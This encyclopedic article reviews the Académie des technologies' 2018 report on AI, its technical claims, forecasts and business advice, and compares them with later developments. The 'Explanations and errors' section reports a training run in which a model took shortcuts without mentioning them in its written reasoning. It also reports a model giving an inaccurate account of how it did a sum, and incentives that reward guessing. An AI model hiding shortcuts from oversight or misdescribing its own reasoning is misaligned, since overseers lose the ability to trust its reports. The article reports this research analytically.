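# The Académie des technologies' 2018 report on the renewal of artificial intelligence and machine learning

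## How the report came to be written, and what it means by machine learning

*Renouveau de l'Intelligence artificielle et de l'apprentissage automatique* (2018) ("Renewal of artificial intelligence and machine learning") is a report of about 100 pages by the Académie des technologies, the French national academy that advises government and the public on technology and its use. The academy defines artificial intelligence (AI) as a field of computing that deals with reasoning and the imitation of human abilities. Machine learning, which overlaps with AI, covers the methods by which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. The academy adopted the report in March 2018, when rapid gains in image and speech recognition had led to heavy investment in the field and much exaggeration about it. The report is mainly for companies. It presents AI as a broad set of tools,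 argues that success with it depends on practice, data and computing power, and concludes that France does strong research but lags in industrial use.

### The academy and the status of its reports

The academy is the youngest of the French academies. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it was created in December 2000 and became a public body by a decree of December 2006. It comes under the research ministry and, according to the Académie des technologies (2026), now has more than 300 members, who elect newcomers and vote on publications. The amendment that proposed its legal mission, in the text of the Assemblée nationale, allowed ministers to put questions to it and also let it choose its own subjects. For the AI report, the academy's commission on information and communication technology (the ICT commission) chose the subject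 itself.

For a *rapport*, a group within the academy drafts the text as part of an agreed programme, a quality committee examines it, the full assembly votes on it, and the academy then makes it public. A *communication* also goes through the quality committee and a debate, but the assembly does not vote on it and it does not commit the academy. The 2018 text is a *rapport*, so it represents the position of the institution and not just of its drafters. The process differs from the usual peer review because the members' expertise runs from energy and housing to food and health, and probably only a minority of those who voted had worked on machine learning.

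### From the first hearing to publication

The ICT commission came to AI through its work on big data. In the academy's report on that subject, published in December 2015, the commission developed the idea of "data as code", the idea that a program's instructions can emerge from examples. That same year it began to ask whether AI was going through a revolution, an acceleration or an evolution, and whether the consequences needed urgent attention. It heard experts from January 2016 to March 2018.

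The assembly approved the text on 14 March 2018, according to the academy's *2018 Activity Report*, and the cover is also dated March. But *Artificial Intelligence Applications Ecosystem* (2018), a summary written on 30 April by Yves Caseau, one of the report's authors, says the academy issued it "earlier this month". The two dates are compatible, since many pages of the published file still carry a layout stamp of 27 March, after the vote. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) dates the summit that accompanied the government's own AI report, by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani, to 29 March. The academy therefore voted two weeks before the summit, but its report probably reached readers afterward. Later in 2018 the academy replaced its commissions with ten thematic divisions.

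The printed list of hearings has 19 entries and 20 names. Caseau describes roughly 20 interviews of two hours each, which makes about 40 hours of testimony over a little more than two years. Nine of the 19 entries are people from companies, counting Patrick Albert, formerly of the software firm ILOG. The commission heard Norm Judah and Bernard Ourghanlian of Microsoft, Jean-Louis Lezaun of IBM, François Laburthe of the travel-booking platform Amadeus, and people from start-ups such as Snips and Zelros. The researchers included Francis Bach and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, and Michèle Sebag of the computing laboratory LRI. The list also includes two of the academy's own members and one senior official, Jacques Serris of the economy ministry's advisory council.

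The most unexpected guest was the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), a group that rejects the aim of building AI. The list includes only Cédric Sauviat as its representative, but the body of the report adds a second, Marie David. The list includes no data protection authority, trade union or consumer body. The lack of a data protection authority matters most, because the academy went on to ask for a looser application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data.

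The academy relied on these hearings and on published reports, books and press articles. The commission ran no surveys or experiments. Phrases like "most of our experts" recur throughout the report, usually without a count and often without a name, so readers cannot tell whether a view came from the researchers or from firms with products to sell. This is a modest problem for claims on the day-to-day difficulty of getting a system to work, which practitioners know best, but a bigger one for claims on how much French companies should spend.

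### Five earlier reports and three open questions

By 2018 there was no shortage of reports on AI, and the commission picked out five as the most important:

- For Inria, Braunschweig (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, coordinated a white paper with contributions from 45 researchers; the academy, which dates it to 2016, recommends it as an introduction to the field and its research priorities.
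- The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, an optimistic document about what AI could do for government, society and the economy.
- France IA's *Rapport de synthèse France Intelligence Artificielle*, of March 2017, came out of a collective exercise with government backing that proposed a French AI strategy. The academy considered it the most important of the French reports, if somewhat dense.
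- For OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices, de Ganay and Gillot (2017), in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, weighed support for AI against public worries. The academy praised their advice on training but found them too sure, in places, of what AI would never manage.
- For the economy ministry's advisory council, Pavel and Serris (2016), in *Modalités de régulation des algorithmes de traitement des contenus*, examined how to regulate the algorithms that select and rank online content. The academy thought this the best reference on the control of such algorithms and took over much of its thinking on testing and certification.

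Serris co-wrote the last of these and then gave evidence to the academy in June 2017. According to the programme in *La stratégie IA en France*, Villani sat on France IA's steering committee before he wrote his own report. The French documents drew in part on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

In the commission's view, all five reports agreed that results had accelerated sharply since 2010, that competitiveness was at stake, that AI needed large volumes of accessible data, that everyone from students to managers needed training, and that progress depended on a network of large firms, start-ups, laboratories and public bodies. The French reports also called for research to move into companies faster. The academy shared this aim but described it as often no more than an incantation.

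On page 12, the Académie set out three tasks that it thought these reports had left open. The first was to separate mere acceleration from a real break. The second was to establish what had become possible, to avoid inflated promises and the disappointment that would follow. The third was to work out what companies needed to benefit, at a time when everyone around them was telling them to adopt the new technology. Throughout its answers, the Académie argues that AI is a tool and not an end in itself, but that mastering it is a strategic matter.

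The report was lightly copy-edited, and its mistakes could confuse anyone who follows up the references, though they don't affect the argument. It dates the France IA report to March 2016 on page 13, but gives the correct date, March 2017, on page 42. It also garbles the title of the OPECST report. It dates the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov to 1996, but Deep Blue won their match in 1997.

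### How a neural network learns

The Académie des technologies prefers to describe AI by a list of fields rather than a single property: perception, natural language, planning, knowledge representation and logical reasoning. It points out that the boundary of AI moves, because once machines do something routinely, such as reading printed characters, people stop thinking of it as intelligence. The academy treats machine learning separately, calling it on page 37 a generic approach with many applications, one that can serve any of these fields and others outside AI.

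Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, and the academy explains its parts on pages 23 to 25. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, each a crude abstraction of a nerve cell. A unit adds up the signals that reach it from the layer before and, if the sum exceeds a threshold, passes a signal on to the next layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a threshold θ, the unit becomes active when

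w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

In image recognition, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or "dog". The network's weights determine what it can do, and nobody sets them by hand.

Backpropagation finds the network's weights. The network starts with arbitrary weights, receives an example with a known answer and produces an output, which is usually wrong. The procedure measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example.

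A single connection is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the right answer is 2. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low. If the error is half the square of the difference, it stands at 0.5, and its slope with respect to the weight is (1 − 2) × 2 = −2. The negative sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. A step of one tenth of the slope raises the weight to 0.7 and the output to 1.4, and the error falls to 0.18. Training repeats this for millions of weights over very many examples. (A strict on-off threshold would give no usable slope, so working networks replace it with a function that responds by degrees.)

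The word "deep" refers to the number of layers in the network. More layers allow a much richer encoding, and the number a task requires seems to depend on the complexity of its structure. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research won the main image-recognition contest with a network of 152 layers. Such networks are hard to train. The academy credits an early advance to training one layer at a time, and notes that later methods, which adjust all the layers together, take much trial and error. Several of its experts called this work "cuisine", without meaning it as an insult, because choosing the settings remained a craft even though the principles were well established and the code was freely available.

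Convolution makes neural networks well suited to images. The network slides a small block of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, across the whole image. The block responds wherever its pattern appears, so the network does not have to learn the same edge separately for every position. Later layers apply the same operation to the results of earlier ones and detect increasingly abstract features, from edges to shapes to whole objects.

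### Supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

The training described so far is supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. It depends on annotated data, meaning examples that people have labelled with the answer or with expert knowledge. The academy notes on page 64 that most applications at the time worked this way.

In unsupervised learning the examples carry no labels, and the program looks for structure in them, for instance by sorting customers into groups with similar habits. Statisticians had long used such methods. The academy thought a more ambitious version was not ready for general use, one in which a system would explore a wider field without labels. The French text may confuse readers because it uses *classification* both for grouping unlabelled data and for assigning items to known categories.

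In reinforcement learning, the program receives a score instead of the right answer. The designer defines an objective function that measures how well the program performs, and the program repeatedly adjusts its parameters to raise its score. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined reinforcement learning with deep networks. Training on recorded games first brought it to a good national standard, and it reached the top level only by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Reinforcement learning does not require a neural network, however. The academy gives the example of Libratus, the program from Carnegie Mellon University that beat leading poker players in 2017 without one.

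### Three causes of the renewal

Neural networks were decades old by 2018, so the academy had to explain why they had begun to work so well only after 2010. It presents its three-part explanation, on pages 43 and 44, as the consensus of the earlier reports.

The first reason for the renewal is faster processors. Training networks of useful size had previously taken too long. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, reduced training time, and graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations in parallel, reduced it even more. The academy puts the gain from GPUs at 100 to 1,000 times. It also reports that practitioners would seldom wait longer than a week for one round of training. Even at the low end of that gain, a round that takes a week on GPUs would take nearly two years without them, and few people would have tried it.

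The second cause is the creation of very large data sets, along with the means to store and manage them. The standard example is ImageNet, a public collection of about 14 million categorised photographs, although the academy gives the number as several tens of millions. The third cause is better algorithms, above all those for training networks with many layers.

Serris gives the same three causes in his introduction to *L'intelligence artificielle* (2018), an issue of the journal Annales des Mines published the same month, but he was a witness before the commission, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The academy's account is more distinctive in the order it gives, in which a technological revolution came first and the algorithms developed as a result. This order supports the report's main thesis, because if the ideas were old and the machines and data were new, then access to machines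 and data decides who gets ahead. The account is plausible, but the academy does not estimate how much each cause contributed, and the three are hard to separate because the extra computing power would have achieved much less without the newer training methods.

The report's wording varies slightly on the question the commission started with in 2015. In the introduction, the academy says it will demonstrate an "acceleration" and warns against reading too much into it. The summary of the consensus describes the change since 2010 as closer to a revolution than an evolution. On page 67, the academy writes of a revolution without qualification, but only in perception, where deep networks had transformed image and speech recognition.

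## What the academy said machine learning could and could not do

Deep networks had transformed perception by 2018, but many of the problems companies bring to AI have little to do with perception. Most of the experts who spoke to the Académie des technologies warned that people were confused about both what AI was and what it could already do. The press wrote about whatever was new, and companies came to equate AI with deep learning. They overlooked methods that would have been easier to use and expected deep learning to solve everything. To address this, the second chapter of the academy's report gives a rough guide to which method suits which problem.

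### A grid for choosing a method

The guide is a grid on page 52. One axis runs from precise questions, such as whether a photograph shows a cracked pipe, to open ones, such as how customers and rivals would react to a new price. The other axis runs from little data to a lot of data. The academy places five families of methods on the grid, and *Artificial Intelligence Applications Ecosystem* discusses each in turn.

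| Question | Data | Family | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Little | Simulated agents | Many small programs, each with its own rules of behaviour, interact, and the analyst studies what emerges |
| Open | Much | Semantic methods | Maps of concepts and their relations help a program search or summarise large bodies of text, as in IBM's Watson |
| Between | Between | Classical data science | Statistical methods sort cases into groups or extrapolate, for instance to detect fraud |
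| Precise | Little | Rules, logic and operations research | A program applies explicit rules, or searches for the best schedule or route |
| Precise | Much | Deep learning | A network of many layers learns to recognise patterns from examples |

Symbolic methods, which reason with explicit rules and logic, had a poor reputation by 2018, but the academy reports thousands of industrial uses for them. Engineers used automatic proof to check software for the Airbus A380 and for the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro. A theorem prover called EQP had settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Simple statistical methods were also widely used for everyday work. Amadeus tried sophisticated methods in its research department but kept simpler, more robust ones in production.

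The academy's own example, in a footnote to the grid, is a chatbot, a program that converses with customers. If a bank had records of only a few hundred conversations, its staff would write rules and scripts, and add some language processing to match each message to a script. A message with the words "lost" and "card" would start the script for blocking a card. A customer who wrote "someone took my wallet" would get no help until somebody added a rule. With millions of recorded conversations, the bank could instead train a neural network on customers' messages and staff's replies. The network would learn that the two messages call for the same reply. The academy thought such a chatbot could become a real expert.

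The grid treats data as something a company has or lacks for its own problem, an assumption that is now outdated. A bank with a few hundred conversations can now start from a general language model, which has already learned from text across the internet, and connect it to the bank's own documents. Patrick Pérez, head of the French laboratory Kyutai, described this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, at the parliamentary hearing recorded in Opecst's *Où va l'IA* (2026). Deep learning can therefore handle the case that the academy assigned to rules. The academy did describe the main idea behind this approach, transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned on one task for another. It also noted that Google let others build on the lower layers of its trained image networks, but it did not foresee that language models could be reused in the same way. It wrote that a chatbot's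 value was strictly proportional to the time spent collecting and preparing its data, a claim that Caseau repeated in *Annales des Mines* and that general models have since disproved.

The wider argument for a toolbox of techniques has held up better. Caseau expected the next breakthroughs to come from combining techniques. The largest, the language model, came mostly from scaling up a single technique, but developers have since combined these models with older tools. Laurent Simon, a specialist in symbolic AI at Bordeaux, told Opecst that a language model can translate a user's problem into a formal description, a task that once required a human expert, and a symbolic program can then solve it with guaranteed logic.

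### Overfitting and chance correlations

The academy's most practical warning, on page 51, is about prediction. A model overfits when it matches the accidents of its training data and then fails on new cases. Suppose a shop's sales rise by about one unit a week, with some random variation, and weeks 0 to 3 bring 0, 2, 1 and 3 units. A straight line has two parameters, and the best-fitting one is

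sales = 0.3 + 0.8 × week.

A straight line fitted to the four observations misses each one by between 0.3 and 0.9, but it forecasts 3.5 for week 4, close to the underlying 4. A cubic curve can pass exactly through all four points because it has four parameters, one for each observation, but it forecasts 14 for week 4.

Chance correlations arise when there are too many variables. The academy mentions studies that link rare diseases to genes. Suppose a laboratory compares ten patients, five of them ill, and measures 20,000 genes, each active or inactive at random. The chance that a given gene's pattern matches the illness in all ten patients is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About 20 genes will therefore match perfectly, although none is related to the disease. With 30 patients, the expected number of false matches falls to about 0.00002.

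The Académie des technologies attributes all these failures to a data set with fewer characteristics than the model has parameters. This is wrong as a general rule, as one of the academy's own examples shows. Microsoft's 152-layer network had about 60 million parameters and learned from about 1.3 million images, or nearly 50 parameters per image, yet it beat every rival on images it had not seen. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) had already shown that standard networks could memorise images with random labels, yet still did well on new images when trained on the true labels.

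*Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes a pattern it calls double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases can fall, then climb to a peak near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then fall again. The cubic curve above is at the peak because only one cubic passes through the four points, however wildly it swings elsewhere. A much larger model can fit the same points in countless ways, and the usual training procedures tend to produce a smooth fit.

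Double descent does not explain everything about today's systems. Large language models often train on far more word fragments than they have parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used 1.4 trillion word fragments to train a model with 70 billion parameters. Overfitting is better understood as flexibility that neither the data nor the training procedure constrains. The academy asked for strict test protocols and people with enough statistics to interpret the first results. That advice doesn't depend on its explanation of overfitting and is still sound.

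Some of the academy's other technical advice was soon outdated. It held that neural networks often needed double-precision arithmetic, with 64 bits per number, to give robust results. Developers instead moved to 16 bits and then to 8, because training tolerates rounding errors well and shorter numbers are faster to process. The academy also warned that more data cannot make everything predictable, citing the weather and share prices. The principle is right, but the weather turned out to be a poor example, because forecasting is now one of the successes of machine learning. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria told Opecst that a Paris team had built weather models as accurate as those of Google and Huawei with far fewer resources.

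### Learning without labels, and common sense

On pages 62 to 64, the Académie des technologies lists four obstacles between narrow AI, which solves one well-defined kind of problem, and general AI, which could handle most problems a person can. Systems could not explain their decisions, judge their own errors, use common sense, or learn broadly without labels. Systems have since largely overcome the limits on common sense and learning without labels, but explaining decisions and judging errors, which matter for trust, remain obstacles.

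The academy was right that the hard part of learning without labels was widening the field a system could explore. Self-supervised learning did this by taking the answers from the data themselves. For example, a program hides the last word of the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and trains a network to predict it. Backpropagation works as it does with labelled examples, but nobody has to label anything, so the training set can grow to include most of the text on the internet. Predicting the next word of any text also requires some knowledge of grammar, geography and arithmetic, so a network trained on this one task develops a broad range of abilities.

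The change was already under way when the academy voted. Google researchers had introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018. The academy's report does not mention transformers. People still rate models' answers in later stages of training, although Pérez told Opecst that models now do some of this tedious annotation and evaluation.

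The academy described common sense as what lets a person bring context to a question. It matters most in language, because speakers leave most of the necessary knowledge unsaid. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy, though grammar alone does not show this. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests AI systems on such sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reported that several systems had scored above 90% by 2019, a year after the academy called common sense one of the hardest problems in AI.

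The academy cited the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is known for bold predictions, as predicting that a chatbot could pass the Turing test, in which a program must pass for a person, in 2030. It considered this date distant. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted by text with a person and a program for five minutes, then chose which one was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a human character, 73% of the time. The test measures imitation over a short time, so this result is weaker evidence of common sense than it may sound.

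Tests of physical understanding are stronger evidence. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google's model scores 87% on ERQA, a set of physical and spatial problems in three-dimensional scenes. The academy had expected common sense to come from large amounts of perceptual experience, but much of it came from text. Researchers still dispute whether text is enough for robots. Yann LeCun, the French pioneer of convolutional networks, has left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions. Jean Ponce, who has worked on them with LeCun, told Opecst that they have so far been used in robotics for relatively simple tasks.

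### Explanations and errors

The Académie des technologies did not think every system had to provide explanations. The Swiss firm Adhoco used machine learning to control homes, where nobody needed explanations. Legal uses did require them, and Jinni, which recommended films and programmes, treated its explanations as a competitive advantage. The academy saw two ways to get explanations from neural networks. Developers could combine networks with symbolic methods or train a network to produce arguments along with its decisions.

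Developers have done the second on a very large scale. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves the answers. But these steps are often not the real grounds for the answer, so they don't solve the academy's problem. Simon compared the steps to a novel in which a character sets out their thoughts, and noted that a system can reason wrongly and still reach the right conclusion.

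*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clear case that Google found by accident. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had changed what the model wrote more than what it did. This is a serious problem for the academy's proposal, because any training that rewards good-looking arguments can have the same effect. Written reasoning is still useful, since much of it reveals what a model is doing, and Google gives the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write there.

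Interpretability research avoids this problem by examining the network's internal calculations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. The research method is promising but incomplete, as it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

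The academy complained that deep networks made fewer mistakes than people but more spectacular ones, without warning. It suggested that networks attach a degree of confidence to each answer, and thought that this would take larger data sets and longer training. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where it gives 80% confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, had found a simpler fix. They divided a trained network's raw scores by a single number chosen on separate data, which removed most of the overconfidence. However, this correction holds only for cases similar to those data, and the academy was worried about abnormal ones.

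Language models have a further difficulty because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so training for high scores encourages guessing. Gerbeau told Opecst in April 2026 that researchers were "very far" from being able to quantify models' uncertainty properly. Ponce says 90% confidence is not enough in robotics, because a robot that gets something wrong may break or hurt someone. Some of the academy's experts had called this a fundamental problem for uses where safety is essential, and they still have a good case.

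### Between "soon" and "never"

Start-ups complained to the Académie des technologies that customers expected magic and were soon disappointed. The academy feared a new "AI winter", like those of the 1970s and late 1980s, when AI fell short of hasty promises. No such winter has come. Some products did disappoint, including Watson, which the academy admitted IBM had probably oversold, but other systems soon did more than Watson's marketing had promised. The warning was reasonable advice for a company about to sign a contract, but it was a poor guide to the field as a whole.

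The academy declined to take sides on the long-term future of AI. Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in computing power would inevitably make machines more intelligent than humans. Other experts replied in books and reports that this would never happen. LeCun took a middle position, saying in 2016 that teaching machines common sense "could take decades". The academy agreed with the physicist Max Tegmark that general AI might arrive within our lifetime or never. For much the same reason, it left the risks of superintelligence to other works.

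Later events have supported this position. Simon told Opecst that nobody in 2018 could have predicted the AI of 2026, which "was not even planned". But the academy didn't always follow its own advice. On page 72 it criticised the World Economic Forum for treating automatic recommendations as comparable to general-purpose chatbots. The academy placed the recommendations in the very short term and the chatbots in the long term. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five years later. The academy was more accurate about search engines. The Forum had put search engines that give direct answers instead of lists of links far in the future, and the academy replied on the same page that direct answers were already beginning to work.

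The academy's most specific forecast was that growth in chips' computing power would slow after 2020, because clock speeds had stalled at around 4 gigahertz and further miniaturisation was becoming too expensive. It also thought it unreasonable to exceed 50 watts per chip, although Nvidia's main AI chip of 2017 already drew up to 300. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that the speed of GPUs was still doubling about every 2.3 years. The academy was right to expect more from specialised chips, which contributed to this growth.

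The number of chips developers used, and how long they ran them, mattered more. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) covers the period from 2010 to May 2024. At a rate of 4x per year, computation grows by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096, in six years, while doubling every two years gives a factor of only 8. Most of the growth therefore came from money and engineering, which a forecast about single chips could not account for.

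The academy reported a strong consensus among its experts that "computing power is not enough", and added that there was no simple relation between computing power and the ability to reason. Strictly speaking, the experts were right. Ponce attributes the success of deep learning to two inventions, convolutional networks and transformers, and self-supervised training was needed as well. But computing power turned out to count for more than the slogan suggests. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's prediction error L falls steadily with the computation C used well in training:

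L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the prediction error by about 11%. Prediction error does not measure reasoning, and the formula does not predict which abilities will appear at which level. But it gave developers a reason to keep spending, and new abilities kept appearing as they spent more.

The argument about limits has moved on to much harder tasks. At hearings for a 2024 parliamentary report, LeCun predicted that progress would slow, as when a digger hits granite, while the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio thought general AI might come very soon. In April 2026, Gerbeau told Opecst that AI had gone in a year from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher. The next month, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated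 reasoning*. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. These results are strong evidence against an early slowdown, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. They are weaker evidence about work whose answers are harder to check.

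## Its advice for French companies, research and skills, and how the report was received

The Académie des technologies credited practice for the fact that some companies got results and others did not. Access to software could not explain the difference, because much of the software the academy described was free to download in 2018, including tools from Google and Facebook.

### AI as a practice

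On pages 53 and 54, the academy describes AI work in a company as a process with four steps:

1. Curate the data, which means collecting them and adding the information needed to interpret them.
2. Choose the methods to try.
3. Integrate these methods with the company's software.
4. Tune the training and validate the results.

The academy thought the hardest work lay in curating the data and validating the results, although the choice of algorithm gets most of the public attention. If a factory wants to predict when its machines will fail, for example, temperature readings are of little use until an engineer has noted which stoppages were breakdowns and which were planned maintenance. Once a model seems to work, somebody must test it on machines that were not in its training data, in case it has overfitted. For integration, the academy rated software skills above scientific ones. Nobody could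 predict how long the whole process would take.

The academy compared practice to an integral. If m(t) is what an organisation invests at time t, in people, data and machines, its practice at time T is

P(T) = ∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt.

If one company invests one unit a year and a rival starts three years later at the same rate, the rival stays three units behind. It would catch up after three years by investing two units a year. A country that has fallen behind therefore needs a sustained effort, and the academy warned that catching up would not be easy.

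Caseau described a harsher process in *Artificial Intelligence Applications Ecosystem*. A better system attracts users, their use produces data, and the data improve the system, so a small disadvantage grows with every cycle. If one country's systems improve by 10% per cycle and another's by 8%, the first country is 44% ahead after 20 cycles.

Old practice does not always keep its value, although both accounts assume that it does. General language models made much of the work on older chatbots obsolete and gave newcomers a chance. The Cour des comptes (2025), which audits public spending, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* that France had one company working on generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten in generative AI some months later. It also found that French industry had become more competitive as a result.

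### Getting ready, and limiting the losses

The Académie des technologies advised companies to create conditions in which useful applications of AI can emerge, since nobody can tell in advance which ones will prove worthwhile. A company that has done this, which it called "IA-ready" (AI-ready), collects data before it knows exactly what they are for. Its teams can add new tools as they appear, and they know enough statistics to distrust a good first result. Caseau, then head of information systems at the tyre maker Michelin, thought many companies should start by asking how they were stopping their teams from developing AI.

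The academy advised companies to keep their shared data on proven systems, without separate stores for each department, and to let small laboratories try new tools on that data. Francis Bach of Inria advised companies neither to do everything themselves nor to outsource everything, because they need trained people who can talk to academics and start-ups. The academy gave the example of the image-sharing site Pinterest, where three employees worked with a professor and two students from Berkeley. In six months they developed a way for users to search using part of a picture.

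The academy admitted that little of this advice was original. Neil Jacobstein had said much the same at Singularity University, a Californian training organisation, and a member of the commission heard it again from young programmers in Bangalore. The academy found this agreement reassuring, but it is modest support for the advice, since people who work with AI have their own reasons to recommend investing in it without delay.

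The advice on budgeting is more distinctive. A business case compares the cost of a project with its expected return, but the academy thought that companies could rarely estimate the return on AI. On pages 70 and 71 it recommends "affordable loss" instead. The company decides how much it can afford to lose, spends no more than that, and drops whatever does not work. Suppose it sets aside €300,000 for ten trials of €30,000 each. It knows its maximum loss without having to forecast any returns. If each trial has a one in ten chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

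1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

This is sensible for small trials, and it is easier to apply now that a company can test a general model for the price of a subscription. But the academy treated data collection and architecture as a separate strategic investment, which will probably cost more than the trials. Affordable loss does not help a board decide how much to invest in them, or when to expand a successful trial.

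### Whether AI would become a service

The Académie des technologies found the complexity of the process reassuring. On page 54, it argued that this complexity was a barrier to entry, which made it less credible that a few giants would hold the skills and sell AI "as a service" to everyone else. It expected centres of excellence to be scattered across many industries. According to Caseau, most of the experts were also sceptical about AI as a service, except for components such as the recognition of specific patterns.

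The argument works only if a system built for one customer is of little use to the next. Hardly any company would pay €100 million for a system that only it could use. But if the same system could serve 10,000 companies, each company's share would be €10,000, and few would build their own. The difficulty of building systems would then favour concentration among a few suppliers. The academy's assumption was reasonable in 2018, when a network trained to find cracks in pipes could not also answer questions from a bank's customers, but today's general-purpose models can attempt both tasks.

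In his introduction to the Annales des Mines issue, Serris had instead expected three models to coexist: many small firms that use open software, companies that pool their data, and leaders such as IBM and Google whose platforms others build on. He called the last model "algorithms that rule the world". The scheme came from his 2016 report with Pavel, which the academy had praised, so the academy had good reason to take the platforms more seriously.

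French legislators are now concerned about market concentration. In *L'entreprise 5.0*, a Senate report on AI in companies, Michallet and Garnier (2026) warn that the American giants could close the market to competitors. The five largest have combined revenue of more than $2 trillion and privileged access to computing power, data and talent. They can also add AI to office software that companies already use. The business platforms of 2018 are also under pressure. In January 2026, new features in Anthropic's Claude set off a fall of nearly $300 billion in the value of software firms, including Salesforce, whose Einstein platform the academy had praised for making AI widely accessible.

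The senators also report opposing arguments. The entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine thinks that AI makes software so easy to use that data and intelligence could move back from the giants to users. Software firms may also adapt, as Adobe has done by offering other makers' models alongside its own. These developments could limit any one supplier's power, but they would not fulfil the academy's expectation that companies would mostly grow their own systems.

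The academy's account of the work companies have to do has held up better. A company can rent a model, but it still has to supply its own data and check the answers. The senators cite a survey by Amazon and Strand Partners in which only 19% of French companies had deployed advanced tools such as agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

### France's lag

France IA had emphasised the strength of French research and was optimistic about the country's competitive position. The Académie des technologies agreed about the research, pointing to Scikit-learn, an influential machine learning library with French origins, and to French researchers behind advances often credited to American companies. But it judged France's position by the size and influence of the companies that use AI, and by their computing power, data volumes and team sizes (p. 79), because it thought counting researchers and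 publications was the wrong test. By these standards it found "un certain retard" (a certain lag) in French industry as a whole, although some large companies were very advanced.

The academy gave no figures for any of these measures. It states flatly on page 77 that France and Europe are behind the United States and China, but on page 79 it calls the question complex and disputed.

In *Artificial Intelligence Applications Ecosystem*, Caseau called the lag a problem of demand, not supply. He argued that France had enough scientists, start-ups and software, but that its executives were less willing than American ones to take risks with new technology. However, he also found France weaker at engineering large systems and slightly short of specialised computing power, which are both supply problems.

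Later figures support him in part. Michallet and Garnier cite the French statistics office INSEE for 2024 and its European counterpart Eurostat for 2025. These are the shares of companies with more than ten employees that used AI:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 18% |
| European average | 13.5% | 20% |
| Denmark | 28% | 42% |

France moved closer to the average, but its distance from Denmark grew from 18 percentage points to 24. A survey by Bpifrance, the public investment bank, found a much higher rate, with 55% of firms with fewer than 250 employees using generative AI in late 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The two sets of figures are not comparable because Bpifrance includes the smallest firms and counts occasional use, which accounts for about two thirds of its total. Also, 4,722 of the nearly 40,000 firms surveyed replied, and firms with an interest in AI may have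 been more likely to do so.

Among the small firms that do not use generative AI and have no plans to, 65% see no use for it in their business, which fits Caseau's diagnosis. However, another Bpifrance survey found that a lack of skills was holding back 26% of company heads. Some of the weak demand therefore comes from a shortage of trained people, which more advertising of AI would not fix.

### Research, salaries and training

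The Académie des technologies thought France and Europe probably needed an "AI plan", which one expert compared to the Apollo programme. The Académie named no sum, but wanted investment at several scales because the applications were varied. It had long argued for more spending on high-performance computers, and it repeated this argument in the report because fast machines allow more rounds of training.

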